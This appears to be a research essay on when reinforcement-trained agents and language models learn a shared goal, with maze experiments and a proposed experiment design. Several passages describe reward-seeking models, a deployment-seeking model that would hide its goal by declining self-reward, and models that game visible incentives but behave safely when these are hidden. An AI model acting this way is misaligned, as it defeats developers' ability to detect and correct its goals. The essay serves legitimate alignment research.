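The regression networks started from random weights and had to learn the general method from scratch. A language model starts reinforcement learning with many goal concepts already, because its pretraining text describes helpful assistants, ambitious students and scheming machines. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes a theory in which pretraining teaches a model to play many characters and later training locks one of them in. If a suitable goal concept already exists, training only has to strengthen it, and the model might adopt a shared goal after very few environments, perhaps even one. Pretraining may also supply several competing goals, in which case one goal's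 initial advantage could matter more than N, as Geodesic's toy model suggests.

### The best case for a goal threshold

Neither the race between circuits nor the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy depends on what the network is learning. Both require one solution that gets harder to learn or store as N grows and another that does not. Separate goals for each environment and a single shared goal meet this requirement if the environments have different targets and the agent can learn to recognize what those targets have in common. Unlike a regression network, an agent may also be able to switch to the general solution without performing worse in training.

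Agents can similarly switch from memorizing training tasks to learning a general skill, as in Wang and colleagues' randomly generated worlds. A single goal is reinforced more often, and Redwood Research suggests that simplicity or regularization might also favor it.

This argument applies well to small agents trained from scratch in environments with a common target. It applies less well to language models, which already have many goal concepts and whose environments often reward different things.

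### When, not which

Even if the argument is right, it doesn't identify the shared goal, which could be cheese, yellow things or reward.

Some shared goals are impossible to tell apart in training. Redwood Research distinguishes a model that seeks the total reward of an episode from one that seeks the "return" on its current action, the sum of later rewards, with more distant ones usually counting less. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode, as is standard for language models, the two models behave identically. They can differ if rewards arrive along the way. Suppose each step of delay halves a reward's weight in the return, and the model can have 1 point now or 3 points two steps later. The first model waits for the 3 points, while the second takes the 1 point because the later reward is worth only 0.75 to it.

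A third possibility is a model that seeks to be deployed. Redwood Research proposes offering a model real control over its own training in an isolated setting. A model that seeks reward on the current episode should give itself the maximum reward if it believes the offer. A model that seeks deployment has a reason to decline, since misbehaving could prevent it from being deployed. All three models would have passed the same threshold, but some would be much harder for developers to detect.

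Any habit that suits every training environment can spread in the same way. In *LegoEnv*, every request required the model to change something. After supervised training in these environments, two weaker models scored five to eight points lower on a test of whether they could recognize when no available tool fit a request. Adding more environments of the same kind would not have corrected this, because they would not have rewarded the model for declining.

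Forecasters also disagree about which goals to expect. Kokotajlo and two colleagues each estimated how likely various goals were to feature prominently in an imagined future system trained on a large variety of tasks. For the goal of being reinforced, they gave 50%, 5% and 20%. They agreed more closely that the system would pursue different goals in different contexts, giving 80%, 90% and 80%. These are guesses, but they count against the idea that varied training will reliably leave a system with one goal.

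### A share or a count?

The goal thresholds that researchers have measured concern which shared goal an agent learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained their corner-seeking mice on fresh mazes at every step, so N was practically unlimited. These mice were already past any threshold in N, because going to the corner is a shared goal.

The researchers' longer runs come closest to the crossover test used in regression, because extra training moved some mice from the dish toward the cheese. But these mice switched from one shared goal to another. Varying the rare levels more did not make up for their rarity. In another test, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the misplaced cheese appear in increasingly large regions around the corner, and standard training did poorly at every size.

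If the number of training mazes, N, is finite, the effect of a given share of exceptions could depend on N. With 1,000 fixed mazes and cheese away from the corner in 1% of them, a mouse can learn to go to the corner and memorize the ten exceptions. With a million mazes and the same share, it would have to memorize 10,000. The mouse might therefore learn to look for cheese when trained on the larger set but not on the smaller one. Standard training on fresh mazes can't test this prediction, because it gives the mouse no fixed list of exceptions to memorize.

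### Skill without a fixed goal

An agent can also become general by learning to pursue whatever goal it is given. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on many string rules, and the networks applied whichever rule was in the input, without any of the rules becoming a permanent aim.

*Greed Is Learned* (Che, 2026) reports a similar dependence on context when incentives are involved. Models of several sizes and families learned to follow a visible incentive when doing so was rewarded, then returned to safe behavior when the incentive was hidden. In a sense, "follow the visible incentive" is a shared goal, because the same rule always applies. But unlike a fixed target, it leads the model to pursue something different whenever the incentive changes.

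Yamin and colleagues also show that general skill requires knowing roughly how one's actions change the environment. If an agent's memory contains enough information to estimate how well it can do on several related goals, one can recover this knowledge from that memory. The knowledge is useful for many goals and doesn't favor any of them, so a sharp rise in performance in new environments could mean that the agent has learned how environments work while its goals stayed the same.

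### An experiment to find the threshold

An experimenter could look for a goal threshold in mazes by building N fixed layouts and always putting the cheese on the same square in each. The mouse would start from a different place each time, so memorizing a route would not be enough. The experimenter would vary N from 1 to 2^14 (16,384), doubling it at each step.

In tests, the experimenter would move the cheese to another square of a familiar maze. These mazes must never appear in training. Two simple programs can serve as benchmarks:

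- The stored-goal benchmark finds the training layout that best matches the walls and takes the shortest path to that maze's usual square.
- The shared-goal benchmark takes the shortest path to the cheese.

Wherever the two paths diverge, the experimenter would record the probability that the mouse's policy gives to each benchmark's move. Wurgaft and colleagues object to measuring only the distance to ridge, so the results should include both probabilities. They should also include how often the mouse reaches neither square, which would suggest a lack of skill. Testing the mouse in new mazes would show whether it still looks for cheese in unfamiliar layouts.

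The crossover test measures whether more training in the same N mazes makes the mouse more likely to go to its stored squares or to the cheese. Each run could last 1.6 billion steps, with tests after 200, 400 and 800 million steps and at the end. The size of the weight updates should stay constant so that the mouse's behavior can still change late in training. We could also compare runs at points where each maze has had equal training. For example, 2,048 mazes after 200 million steps and 16,384 mazes after 1.6 billion both give each maze about 98,000 steps.

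The experiment would need a modest amount of computing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed about 40 minutes on one graphics processor for 200 million steps of standard training. At that speed, ten runs at each of the 15 values of N would take about 800 processor-hours, less than the 1,200 they used for their main experiments.

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| More training favors the stored squares at small N and the cheese at large N | There is a goal threshold like the one in regression |
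| More training favors the cheese at every N | The shared goal is easier to learn from the start, and N does not decide the outcome |
| More training favors the stored squares at every N | Extra mazes at most delay memorization within the range tested |
| The mouse first pursues the cheese and later the stored squares | The shared goal is transient, at least at that N |
| Runs at the same N split into two groups | Small differences early in training decide the outcome, as in a race |

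A few variations would test the explanations. Hiding distant squares would give the stored goal an advantage in reward, which should make the shared goal less stable. Teaching the mouse to recognize cheese beforehand would imitate pretraining and, if the race account is right, lower the threshold. The experimenter could find out which shared goal the mouse has learned by offering it pairs of objects, such as white cheese and a yellow brick, and scoring its choices as Brown and Young did. Varying the target between mazes and marking it with a sign could test whether the mouse learns to read its goal from the situation.

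Several studies from 2026 include parts of this experiment. Brown and Young measured preferences in detail, *LegoEnv* describes training in over a thousand environments, and *Physics of RL* reports simulations of the effect of adding environments.

An experimenter can separate two goals in a language model by changing what the model believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did. They first tried changing beliefs about one authority at a time, such as the grader or the company's leadership. This failed because models inferred that the other authorities wanted the same thing. Giving two authorities opposite preferences solved the problem in most tests on models they had trained to please a known authority. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still sided slightly with the grader in three of four sets of tests. The model they started from, gpt-oss-120b, already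 leaned toward the grader. An experiment on N would therefore have to measure each model before and after reinforcement learning and compare the changes.
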